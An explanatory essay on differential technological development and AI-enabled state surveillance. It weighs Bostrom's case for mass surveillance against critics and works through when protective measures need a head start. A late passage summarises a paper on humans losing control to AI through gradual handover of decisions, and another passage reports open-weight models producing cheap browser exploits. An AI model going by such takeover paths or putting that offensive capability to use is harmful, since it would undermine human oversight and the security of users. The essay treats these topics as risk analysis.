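# Differential technological development and AI surveillance: why protective measures need a head start

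## What differential technological development means

Differential technological development is the strategy of trying to influence the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective technologies come before the risks they counter. People who follow it speed up protective work, such as vaccines, encryption or AI safety methods, and where possible slow work that makes harm easier. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002, in an essay on threats to human survival, and other researchers have since applied the idea to climate change, biotechnology and AI.

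The practice is much older than the term. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg suggests that the first case may have been the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and spread knowledge of siege defence to threatened cities, hoping to make aggressive war impractical.

One harmful application of AI already exists. States use AI to identify, track, read and score people (AI monitoring, for short), and a state that watches a whole population this way, without suspecting anyone in particular, is carrying out mass surveillance. Under differential technological development, protections would come into wide use first. Whether anyone can achieve this depends on some general ideas that people mostly developed with pathogens and runaway machines in mind, rather than police cameras.

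### Three definitions

Bostrom (2002) argued in *Existential Risks* that a technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to stop, at least in a world of many independent powers and where production takes no rare materials or big factories. An imperfect ban is sometimes good enough, as with ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating nanobots could end humanity. He thought people can still affect how fast technologies develop and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed that people try to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and bring beneficial ones into use sooner, above all any that make other technologies less hazardous. For biotechnology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

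Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, restated this as the principle that we should slow dangerous and harmful technologies, especially those that raise existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster), and accelerate beneficial ones, especially those that reduce such risks from nature or other technologies. He also extended it to technologies that could devastate civilisation without causing an existential disaster. Ideally, protective technologies would arrive before the dangerous ones. Where they can't, he wanted the gap kept as short as possible, so that other countermeasures or luck might get people through it.

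In 2002 Bostrom wrote of slowing the *implementation* of dangerous technologies, and in 2019 of slowing their *development*. This small difference in wording matters for surveillance. Nobody can now delay the invention of face recognition, but a city can still delay connecting it to every camera, which the 2002 wording covers.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) changed the idea more deeply. In its original abstract, the principle is "leveraging risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing". Bostrom's definitions require someone to sort technologies into dangerous and beneficial ones. A planner using this principle instead starts from a specific risk, looks for technologies that reduce it, and asks whether they could arrive sooner relative to the technology that causes it. With computer vision, for example, the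 planner only has to decide whether a particular protection should be in place before a particular use, not whether the technology as a whole is good for humanity.

Their model case is climate change, where governments and companies advanced low-emission energy to replace fossil fuels. Sandberg reports that the price of a solar module has dropped by about 20 per cent with every doubling of the total volume shipped, so people who bought modules before the price was competitive helped to make solar power competitive sooner.

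The 2022 version is still demanding, because it requires people to foresee what a technology will do and to shift its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude only that both are "sometimes viable", and in a later revision they describe the approach as one way to generate policy options, not a substitute for broader governance. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the approach but keeps its substance.

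Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon proposed a related but broader concept, differential intellectual progress. Tomasik quotes their definition in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* as "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress". The concept covers philosophy and science as well as technology, and Tomasik extends it to education, habits of reflection and institutions for cooperation.

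### Why order, if everything arrives anyway

The strategy rests on a claim about the long run that Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, called the technological completion conjecture. It holds that, as long as scientific and technological efforts do not effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Under this conjecture, funders who neglect a line of research delay its result but do not prevent it. Other people's work keeps improving instruments and general understanding until even a tiny effort can finish the neglected research, or until somebody reaches the same capability by an indirect path.

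Bostrom named two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach even with indefinitely long effort. Or people might never develop a capability within their reach, even though research in general continued. Sandberg illustrates the conjecture with Leonardo da Vinci's airscrew, which preceded the helicopter by centuries, and Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator, conceived in the 1820s and mostly built by 1991. These examples give the conjecture little support because he chose them from ideas that were eventually realized.

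The strategy doesn't need the full conjecture, though. It is enough that many harmful capabilities will probably arrive despite efforts to stop them. Banning one of these delays it, and how much the delay helps depends on what people build in the meantime. Putting a protection in place makes the eventual danger smaller, while building nothing leaves it the same, though institutions may have improved by then. The conjecture therefore shifts attention from banning technologies to the order in which people develop them.

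The history of bans points in the same direction, though less dramatically. Sandberg reviewed about twenty attempts to ban or restrict a technology, from margarine to blinding lasers. Bans tended to work where the technology needed large, costly and visible infrastructure, where few people wanted it, or where one body could decide and enforce. They tended to fail where small groups could develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, where the incentives were strong, or where many parties had a say. He found no ban that was completely effective. File sharing continued despite prosecutions around the world, while nuclear weapons, which need scarce material and conspicuous plants, have spread slowly.

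In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) thinks Bostrom was too quick to dismiss bans. House locks are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. This seems right, and it is compatible with the strategy, since an imperfect ban can be one way to change the order in which technologies are developed.

The order in which capabilities arrive can matter even if all of them arrive eventually. The conjecture concerns only which capabilities people end up with. It leaves open what happens on the way there, and Bostrom is explicit that obtaining a capability does not mean using it in a particular way, or using it at all. For example, every government could have the ability to run a face search on every passer-by without every government doing so.

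The order in which technologies arrive can be decisive. Sandberg points out that there is no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long-range sea voyages, and that the opposite order would have prevented massive pandemics in the New World. The first technology in a field can also influence later ones by attracting investment and users, setting the technical standard, and shaping the law and public attitudes. A government that acquires software to read messages in bulk faces a different problem if hundreds of millions of people already use encrypted messaging than if its citizens have never had private messages.

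Sandberg argues that people can change the order in which technologies arrive, partly because many technologies develop slowly and independently of each other, which leaves their sequence largely to chance and choice. AI may weaken that premise. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, AI that can meaningfully substitute for human researchers would probably compress decades of technological development into years or months. Protective research would speed up too, but laws, procurement and public habits might not, so protections that depend on them could arrive late even if they were invented early.

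### The kinds of technology

Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs, Jacob Swett, Allan Dafoe and Anders Sandberg developed the 2022 version. Their summary, *Differential technology development: preprint on the concept*, distinguishes four kinds of technology. One kind increases risk. The other three are protective, meaning they lower the risk from another technology by making it safer, defending against it or replacing it.

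| Kind | What it does | Everyday example | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Causes insidious harm, or could cause a catastrophe | A coal-fired power station | Face recognition that names everyone at a demonstration |
| Safety | Modifies the risky technology so that it does less harm | Carbon capture at the power station | A lock in the face-search software that blocks any search without a court order |
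| Defensive | Lowers the risk without modifying the risky technology | A seat belt | End-to-end encryption, which stops AI software from reading messages in transit |
| Substitute | Gives similar benefits with less risk | Solar panels | A sensor that counts a crowd and records no faces |

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Sandberg counts seat belts and airbags as defensive because they leave the basic car alone, but an engineer could just as well call an airbag a modification of the car. The label matters less than whose cooperation each protection needs. A safety technology works only if whoever operates the risky system installs it and leaves it switched on, and a substitute works only if the operator is willing to settle for it. The people at risk can often adopt a defensive technology themselves.

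Permissive action links show how a protection can exist but go unused when its operators don't want it. The United States began fitting these code locks to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s to prevent unauthorised use. The military resented them, and as Sandberg recounts, their introduction lagged for many years even though they were mandatory; the codes may have been deliberately set to all zeros. The head start that the strategy seeks is therefore best measured as the time between wide use of a protection and wide use of the harmful application, rather than the time between their inventions.

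In the wider debate on AI, the usual example of a safety technology is alignment, the attempt to design AI systems that are motivated to behave well, or at least do not pursue goals hostile to human flourishing. Sandberg finds the ordering very clear here, since disaster seems likely if powerful AI arrives before a method of ensuring its safety. Developers have at least some reason of their own to want that method, because an out-of-control AI would endanger them too. But a police ministry that wants to know who attended a demonstration has no such reason to want the court-order lock.

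### Offence, defence and dual use

How much a head start can achieve depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to do harm with a technology compared with how hard it is to prevent that harm. Nuclear weapons need rare substances that are expensive to refine, which has given governments something to guard. Sandberg asks the reader to imagine that household ingredients, used cleverly, could set off a nuclear chain reaction. Civilisation might very plausibly not have survived once this became known.

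In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom concedes that differential technological development is not a solution on its own where protection is much harder to develop than the means of destruction, or where destruction keeps its advantage even once both technologies are mature, though it can gain a little time. Where a mature protection does hold, the head start only has to cover the dangerous period before that protection is ready. Speeding up everything has no predictable effect on the balance between protection and destruction. Bostrom suggested in 2002 that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would shorten the period of vulnerability to nanotechnology by hastening the defences. Nielsen answers that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders.

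Dual-use is a separate idea from the offence-defence balance, though the two often come up together. The balance concerns how difficult attack and defence are, while a technology is dual-use if people can use it both to protect and to harm. Nielsen's examples include the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed for the United States. It would have protected American cities, but many analysts held that it would also have made an American first strike more likely, since the country would have had less to fear from retaliation. Likewise, the same face-matching software can find a missing child or the organiser of a labour strike. Speeding up a dual-use technology for protection therefore also speeds it up for harm.

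### Surveillance by the state

Mass surveillance is an awkward case for differential technological development. In 2002 Bostrom worried about dangerous capabilities spreading to many independent powers, and he looked largely to responsible governments for defence. He even listed surveillance among the technologies worth promoting. With AI monitoring, the state is usually the one doing the harm, and it is often the first and best-funded user, so the harm can begin before the technology spreads to anyone else. The same state writes the laws and runs or licenses the networks on which protection depends. It can outlaw an encrypted messaging service, order telephone companies to block it, or decline to build protections into its own software. It can also try to delay protective technology. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of advanced encryption because of concerns about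 crime and national security. According to Sandberg, the effort failed largely because algorithms and code are so easy to carry across borders. Sandbrink and colleagues expect their approach to inform government research funding, regulation, philanthropy and corporate responsibility. In an authoritarian country, the state doing the monitoring controls the first two, so most of the work of giving protective measures a head start falls to private funders, companies and governments abroad.

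## Deciding whether a technology protects or harms

Those funders, companies and governments must first decide what counts as protection. If they get this wrong, they speed up the harm they meant to prevent. Sandberg describes a mechanism that makes such mistakes likely, the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any one of many independent actors can take a step that affects everybody. Even if they all mean well, their judgements vary, so the more of them there are, the more likely it is that at least one will mistake a harmful step for a good one. A hundred foundations can turn down a dangerous project and the next one can still pay for it. Protective work also needs only one convinced funder, but this helps only if that funder has judged the work correctly.

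Surveillance is the hardest technology to classify. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom recommended promoting it because it would make necessary regulation easier to enforce. He conceded in a footnote that dictatorships could use it too, just as "hammers can be used to crush skulls." His remedy was two-way transparency, an idea from the writer David Brin, in which citizens can watch the agencies that watch them. He worked out the argument in full seventeen years later.

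### The case for surveillance as protection

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asks what would have happened if atomic bombs had been easy to make. Suppose Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had discovered that a bomb could be made from a battery, a piece of glass and a metal object. He could hardly have kept this secret. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, and before long any inventive science student could have worked out the method.

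Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose, and countries can't reliably solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

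For weapons as easy as Szilard's imaginary one, he reaches surveillance by elimination:

1. Some people would use such a weapon. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would do so and could not be deterred. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people.
2. Changing people's motives helps less than one might expect. Nobody knows whether devastation would take one such person or thousands, so he guesses that halving their number would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.
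3. Secrecy fails because other people can rediscover the method, and nobody can confiscate all the world's glass, metal and batteries.
4. That leaves catching people while they prepare. Since nobody knows in advance who they are, the state has to be able to watch everyone.
5. The state must build this system before the discovery. Building it would take many years, while the warning might be a matter of days or hours.

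Step 5 is differential technological development in its purest form, with surveillance as the protection that needs a head start.

Bostrom illustrates such a system with a "freedom tag" that everybody wears around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send encrypted video and sound to a computer system, where AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects in real time. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" reviews the feed and can question the wearer, or send a police unit or a drone. Software blurs intimate body parts, and can hide faces and names until investigators need them. If the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of the other ways a government could use the system.

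He doesn't recommend building the surveillance system. He presents the argument as one reason in favour of surveillance, with a strength that roughly matches the probability of the hypothesis, and doesn't judge the overall balance. The costs he lists include despots protecting themselves from rebellion, and people becoming guarded and conventional because they believe everything is on the record. Keeping the system on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which is a risk even if nobody intends to use it. He partly answers these concerns by suggesting that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in panic.

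How much Bostrom claims about mass surveillance is disputed. In the comments on *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, one reader objects that Bostrom calls it necessary only if a single malicious person could start a pandemic that kills billions. The claim is conditional, as the reader says, but the condition is broader. Bostrom thinks civilisation would need ubiquitous surveillance to have any *general* ability to cope with inventions that let individuals cause mass destruction.

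Even if every step of the argument is right, it supports little of today's AI monitoring. It favours being able to suppress, very reliably, acts that almost everyone condemns. Attending a demonstration is not such an act, and street cameras can't see someone assembling a weapon in a kitchen. A government that wanted partial protection could start with Bostrom's narrower suggestions, such as requiring background checks in certain biology laboratories or leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers. He also expects domestic surveillance to do little against wars between states, and thinks it could make them worse.

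One of Bostrom's footnotes describes a case in which surveillance could do harm. He imagines rulers who would kill much of their own population to keep power, but who hold back today because doing so would cause revolts and wreck the economy. A centralised AI police force could remove the fear of revolt. Bostrom adds that such a ruler, being already secure, would often have less reason to kill. Even so, surveillance in this scenario helps to create the kind of vulnerability it is supposed to remove.

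### Why informed people disagree

Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default. His disagreement with Bostrom is partly about what kind of world we live in. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) describes a rough converse of Bostrom's hypothesis, called the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even with policing and global governance as weak as they are now. Nielsen implicitly believed this for most of his life, but now takes the Vulnerable World Hypothesis seriously.

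Neither view is easy to test. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would have little experience of fire, since carbon dioxide smothers it. But magnesium burns so hot that it can pull oxygen from carbon dioxide, so once somebody understood enough chemistry to light the sand, the fire could burn everything in its path. Until then, they would have had every reason to think their planet was safe.

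People also disagree about technologies that are much less exotic. Nielsen's examples, besides the missile shield, include these:

- **Second-strike forces**, which let a country retaliate after a nuclear attack. They can devastate another country, and they also discourage anyone from attacking in the first place. Which effect is larger may depend on the country's institutions and military doctrine, and on how easily it could use the same forces to strike first.
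- **Vaccines.** Nielsen thinks they are clearly protective on balance. But a government could deny them to a group it wants to harm, or immunise its own side before spreading a disease.
- **Geoengineering**, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Bostrom warns against forms that would let individuals change the climate on their own, while others see a defence against global warming. The climate scientist Alan Robock has warned that it could disrupt the Indian monsoon and so threaten the food supply of a considerable part of the world's population.
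- **Brain-computer interfaces.** Some people expect them to help humans keep up with AI, and others expect them to give companies and governments influence over what people think.

Nielsen reports that people often deny that such cases are ambiguous, even though some find a technology obviously defensive and others find it obviously offensive. He wonders whether the category is defined well enough to be useful at all. He advises re-evaluating repeatedly and getting independent judgements from people with different backgrounds.

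In most of the examples, the dispute is about who will hold the technology and under what rules, and hardly at all about how it works. Nielsen similarly points out that a pathogen's danger depends on the immunity of the people it reaches as well as on its own biology. This is another reason to judge whether particular uses of a technology protect or harm, and to do so separately for each place.

People's experience of government also affects whether they see a technology as protective or harmful. Rob Wiblin, interviewing the programmer Vitalik Buterin for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggested that trust in authority might be the hidden source of many disputes about AI. Wiblin grew up in Australia, where the authorities made mistakes but were broadly trustworthy. Buterin, who comes from Russia, proposed asking whether you would accept total power for a major government picked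 at random, rather than for your own. This seems a fair question for anyone who designs monitoring tools, since designers rarely get to choose everyone who will later own them.

### Protection that doesn't empower the centre

Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, has turned this worry into a rule for choosing technologies. In *d/acc* (2025), he calls for "decentralized and democratic differential defensive acceleration", by which he means that builders should make defence easier relative to attack without relying on giving central authorities more power. He cites the freedom tag as an example of what people propose when they want safety and stop caring about decentralisation, and objects that "the center is often itself the source of risk".

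Buterin takes his examples from the Covid pandemic. He suspects that research funded by major governments may have caused it, a claim that remains contested, and he faults the World Health Organization for taking years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. State surveillance illustrates his point better, because the authority that is supposed to provide the protection is the danger. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he describes how the Russian authorities let a protest take place, identify the participants from camera footage with face recognition, and come for them days or months later.

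In an earlier essay he argued that governments used to be limited by how much their officials could pay attention to, and that AI may remove this limit. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, asks why Apple, Google and Microsoft behave much better than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, even though they know far more about their users than the Stasi knew about East Germans. The usual explanations are that companies have no prisons and that customers can leave, but Nielsen finds neither fully convincing. Whatever the explanation, collecting the data is evidently not enough to produce a police state, so a ban on every centralised system would also prohibit some harmless ones.

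Buterin's criterion also assumes that a decentralised defence exists, but there may be none against Szilard's imaginary bomb. Buterin accepts that spreading power without strengthening defence leaves a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody posing as a protector and then staying in charge permanently. He would even accept one central emergency power, a pause on most industrial AI computing, if he were convinced that legal liability was too weak. The criterion works best as a presumption against centralised protection. People who propose such protection should have to show that no decentralised alternative would be enough, and that somebody can restrain whoever controls it.

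### Questions to ask of a particular tool

**Who controls it?** The answer should include later owners as well as the present one. Bostrom quotes Julian Sanchez, who imagines a government that requires cameras in homes but, for many years, scrupulously follows the law and activates them only with a warrant. Sanchez worries that the cameras would be hard to dismantle if worse people came to power.

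**Can the owner remove the technology's limits?** The freedom tag has elaborate privacy protections, but the state runs both the tag and the protections. A limit is much stronger if the owner can't remove it, or can remove it only with the agreement of someone who might refuse.

**Can people undo the misuse?** Sandberg points out that when the worry is an irreversible effect, a simple way to reverse it clearly helps. An agency can delete a database, but people can't change their faces the way they change a password.

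Sandberg uses three conditions from the science-policy scholars Sarewitz and Nelson to judge whether a technology will work as a technical fix. First, the technology should largely embody the cause and effect that connect the problem to its solution, so that using it acts on the problem directly. Second, people should be able to judge its effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria. Third, research should be improving an existing, standardised technical core, because wholly new tools may arrive late or never.

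Sandberg's conditions show whether a tool is likely to work, but not whose interests it serves. A police force using face recognition to find the organiser of a strike can meet all three, because the software matches the face directly, the police can easily tell whether they found the right person, and the technology is mature. The questions about control, limits and reversal are meant to identify such cases.

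All of this requires some foresight. Hiram Maxim expected his machine gun to make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet military censors saw no reason to suppress Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that reflect no radar, and American engineers later used it for the stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the risk comes from a technology's defining feature, when improvement is incremental, or when the technology spreads slowly or under control. Face recognition meets his first condition because its purpose is to identify people.

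### Four cases

| Tool | Who controls it | Do limits bind the owner? | Can people undo misuse? | Does it work as a fix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City-wide face recognition | Police or city government | Only if outsiders can enforce them | Stored data, yes; an arrest or beating, no | Yes, for finding a known person |
| End-to-end encryption | The people who are communicating | Yes, against the network's operator | Rarely | Yes, against reading messages in transit |
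| Monitoring that reveals one agreed fact | Several key-holders | Only if the key-holders are independent | Partly, if nobody keeps the raw data | Yes, for facts that are easy to define |
| A model that finds software flaws | Whoever has access | Only while the developer supervises its use | No, once somebody has stolen data | Yes, if somebody installs the repairs |

Whether city-wide face recognition protects or harms depends on a country's institutions. A system that looks only for missing children may do more good than harm if courts can refuse searches and newspapers can report abuses. Where one party runs the police, the courts and the press, the same software is harmful, even with a rule limiting it to missing children. The decision is harder in a country with good courts today and an uncertain future, because whoever governs next will be able to search the footage stored now. People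 can reasonably disagree about how likely a bad successor must be before the cameras are a mistake, but deleting the footage quickly makes that disagreement matter less.

**End-to-end encryption** does well on control, because a government that runs the network can't read messages in transit as long as the devices at both ends are secure. But Sandberg lists encryption among the technologies whose overall value people still dispute. Criminals use it, and in a vulnerable world so would the people Bostrom most wants to catch. Anyone who believes his hypothesis therefore has a reason to hesitate about supporting encryption, but perhaps a weaker one than it seems. Bostrom observes that a state with freedom tags wouldn't need to break encryption, because it could watch what people type. Encryption would hinder lesser forms of surveillance, but those would also be much less reliable against a lone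 attacker working in a kitchen.

It is easier to tell whether a technology protects or harms when the threat is specific. Sandberg counts encryption that can withstand quantum computers as a clear example of differential technological development, because people can foresee the threat and build the defence in time. He names the US National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, among those racing to prepare this encryption.

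**Monitoring that reveals one agreed fact** has support on both sides of the surveillance argument. Bostrom calls this approach structured transparency. Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could run, and a decision-maker would see only the information she legitimately needs. An airport sniffer dog is a low-tech example, since it reacts to explosives and reveals nothing else about the contents of a suitcase. Cryptography can do something similar with data. For example, a zero-knowledge proof lets a person prove a statement, such as that she is over eighteen, without revealing anything more.

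Buterin relies on the same tools in his scenario of a pandemic in 2042. Thousands of people share readings from pocket air testers. Zero-knowledge proofs and differential privacy (adding statistical noise so that nobody can pick out one person's data) reduce the risk that anyone leaks the readings or uses them for something else. The freedom tag's inventor and one of its sharpest critics therefore recommend related designs.

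Limits on what a surveillance system reports can fail in several ways. A camera that reports only weapons still films everything, so somebody has to make sure that the footage isn't kept. Dividing the keys among three ministries may not prevent abuse in a one-party state, where the ministries can act as one owner. Whoever can update the software can also change what it reports from "is carrying a gun" to "attended a banned meeting". The system also needs a clear criterion of success, which exists for detecting explosives but not extremism. Bostrom claims only that there might be no fundamental barrier to a system that is effective and "somewhat resistant" to abuse, and he adds that a system that works as intended might still inspire imitations without its safeguards. Nielsen has sketched a related idea, provably beneficial surveillance, and calls it speculative for now. Until somebody can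 show that the limits would hold under a hostile owner, it makes sense to fund research on such designs and to be much more careful about deploying them.

**A model that finds software flaws** is the least settled case. A hospital can use it to find and repair a weakness in its own systems, but a security service can use it to break into a journalist's phone and read her messages before they are encrypted. It works well as a technical fix because repairing a flaw removes the cause of the problem, and an engineer can check whether the old attack still works. But the answers to the questions about control change with each stage of the model's release. The model mostly protects while its developer shares it only with people who maintain widely used software. Once anyone can download it, the developer can no longer supervise its users.

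Even then, the model may protect more than it harms if the owners of vulnerable machines have already installed their repairs. Buterin would push them to do so by making them liable when an AI hijacks their equipment and causes a catastrophe. The same release protects a hospital that repairs its systems in a week but exposes one that takes a year, so nobody can classify the model as protective or harmful without knowing when it is released and when repairs are installed.

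## Working out how long a head start protection needs

Planning protection takes dates as well as definitions. The argument for a head start has four premises:

1. Harmful capabilities spread, and nobody can recall them afterwards.
2. Protection takes time to deploy after somebody has invented it.
3. The harm done in the meantime may be lasting.
4. A state that has gained control can block protection that arrives later.

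A head start is useful if harmful capabilities spread and protection is slow to deploy. How much damage a delay does depends on whether the harm lasts and whether the state can block protection. There is good evidence, most of it from computer security, that capabilities spread and that protection is slow to deploy, but much less evidence on the other two points.

### Harmful capabilities spread

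Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are the clearest case, because their developers can never withdraw them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares them with closed models, which people can use only through the developer. The open model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. Open models can also be cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's closed Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

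Other estimates of the gap differ somewhat. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the research organisation's findings, puts it at six to seven months for hacking in October 2026 and four months for general ability in May. *How far behind are open models?* puts it at eight to ten months on tests with private questions, but only four to six on public ones. Tests whose questions developers can see may therefore make open models look closer than they are. These estimates vary too much to show that the gap is steadily closing, but all are under a year.

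Researchers use the term "adaptation buffer" for the time before a new capability becomes available to almost anyone. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a letter urging companies to use this "defenders' window" to fix old weaknesses, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, and its chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. If he is right, attackers will still have an advantage for a while when both sides get the same model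 on the same day.

State surveillance spreads differently, because a police ministry can buy or commission software without waiting for an open release. Once the software runs on the ministry's own computers, nobody outside can switch it off. Cameras and data centres are conspicuous enough to ban by Sandberg's criteria, but the government that would have to ban them wants them.

In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann guessed that secrecy in science lasts "perhaps half a decade", and that any separation of useful from harmful subjects would dissolve within a decade. The economist Matt Clancy (2024) quotes this pessimistic passage in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* but finds some encouragement in it, because several years of separation might be very valuable if AI could soon transform society.

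### Protection is slow

Software is among the fastest protections to distribute, but it still takes months to reach everybody. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the browser maker ordinarily keeps detailed reports of a flaw private for several months after shipping the repair, because some people are slow to update. AI makes this delay more dangerous, because attackers can use it to turn a published repair into an attack before users receive the repair. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to study Firefox repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. They produced working one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

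Military protection takes far longer. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) point out that even modest changes to American nuclear warheads typically take a decade. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Planners could live with such delays while science moved at a predictable pace, but the researchers expect AI to make that pace less predictable. They also describe a deep reluctance to pay in advance for protection against threats that may never appear, so the work starts late too. They work at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories they want the government to adapt, which gives them some interest in the conclusion, though the construction dates don't depend on it.

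Delay can also weaken a protection. Sandberg cites a rule from security engineering that security should be "built in, not bolt-on". Security added to a finished project often has little effect because of decisions made earlier.

Crises can speed up research. Clancy reports that about 5 per cent of new academic papers published after May 2020 concerned Covid-19, and that the main American agency for infectious disease research received large funding increases in response to AIDS. But everyone could see those epidemics, and governments wanted to stop them. People often don't know that the police are reading their messages, and a government that is reading them has no wish to fund protection against its own surveillance. It would be unwise to count on a similar rush of research into protective measures.

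The move to quantum-resistant encryption shows that protection can start early. The world was already replacing older encryption methods and testing new ones when AI became good at finding weaknesses in them. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thinks there "could not be a better time" for this ability to emerge, unless AI undermines all the hard mathematical problems on which encryption rests. Researchers can find weaknesses in the new methods before billions of people depend on them.

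### Lasting harm and blocked protection

Fixing a security flaw doesn't recover the messages that a security service has already stolen through it. If the service has stored encrypted messages that it can't yet read, adopting better encryption later won't protect them. Other harms are easier to reverse. For example, a person wrongly refused a train ticket can travel once somebody corrects the mistake.

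The central claim of *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a study of finance, is that only prevention built in beforehand can reduce the irreversible part of the losses from AI-assisted attacks. This is nearly true by definition. It is harder to determine how much of the harm is irreversible. For AI monitoring, that depends on how long the state keeps its data and what it does to the people it finds.

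It is harder to show that a state can block later protection. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a path on which people hand important decisions to AI, gradually lose their influence, and finally lose any realistic means of regaining it. The paper is about humanity as a whole, but a state could follow a similar path if it used AI monitoring to find the people who would build, distribute or campaign for protection. Police purchases might also help improve the monitoring software.

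Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step on such a path needs its own evidence, and here the evidence is mixed. The US government failed to hold back encryption in the 1990s, but it faced independent courts and companies that could sell abroad. An authoritarian government can imprison developers and remove apps from shops. Code still crosses its borders, so such a government can probably make protection rarer and more dangerous to use but not stop it completely. This premise is the weakest of the four, but where it holds, it matters more than the others.

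### What a year is worth

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Harmful use begins in month 12 and does one unit of harm a month to a population without protection. A fully effective protection begins to spread at an even pace in month 6 and reaches everybody 24 months later.

- In month 12 the protection has been spreading for 6 of its 24 months, so it covers 25 per cent of people and leaves 75 per cent exposed.
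- It reaches everybody in month 30, which is 18 months after the harm begins.
- During those 18 months the exposed share falls in a straight line from 0.75 to zero, so it averages 0.375. The harm that gets through is 18 × 0.375 = 6.75 units.

If the protection starts 12 months earlier, it covers 75 per cent of people when the harm begins and everybody six months later. The exposed share averages 0.125 over those six months, so 6 × 0.125 = 0.75 units of harm still occur. The extra year therefore prevents eight-ninths of the harm.

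More generally, if R months of the rollout remain when the harm begins, and the whole rollout takes S months, the harm is R² ÷ (2S). Because R is squared, each extra month of head start prevents less harm than the one before. Moving the start from month 6 to month 5 prevents 0.73 units of harm, while the last of the 12 extra months prevents only 0.27. To prevent all the harm, the rollout would have to start 24 months before harmful use does.

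The example also shows why the head start should be measured from wide use of the protection to wide use of the harmful application. If "wide use" means use by half the population, the later project reaches it in month 18, six months too late, even though it begins six months before the harmful application. The earlier project reaches it in month 6.

Exposure can also be reduced without starting sooner. Delaying the harmful use by a year also cuts the harm to 0.75 units, and halving the rollout to 12 months, while still starting in month 6, cuts it to 1.5. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) finds a similar benefit from speed. It models a defender who decides how much to spend on finding flaws and on responding to attacks, and an attacker who then decides how hard to try. When attacks were very cheap, the best plan put all the additional investment into faster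 response. The expected time under compromise was 0.30 with that plan, compared with 0.79 with a plan that could improve only the finding of flaws.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that protective work can also bring the danger forward, because AI is dual-use. If starting a year earlier also brought the harmful use forward by six months, 3 units would get through instead of 0.75. If it brought the harmful use forward by a year, the head start would gain nothing.

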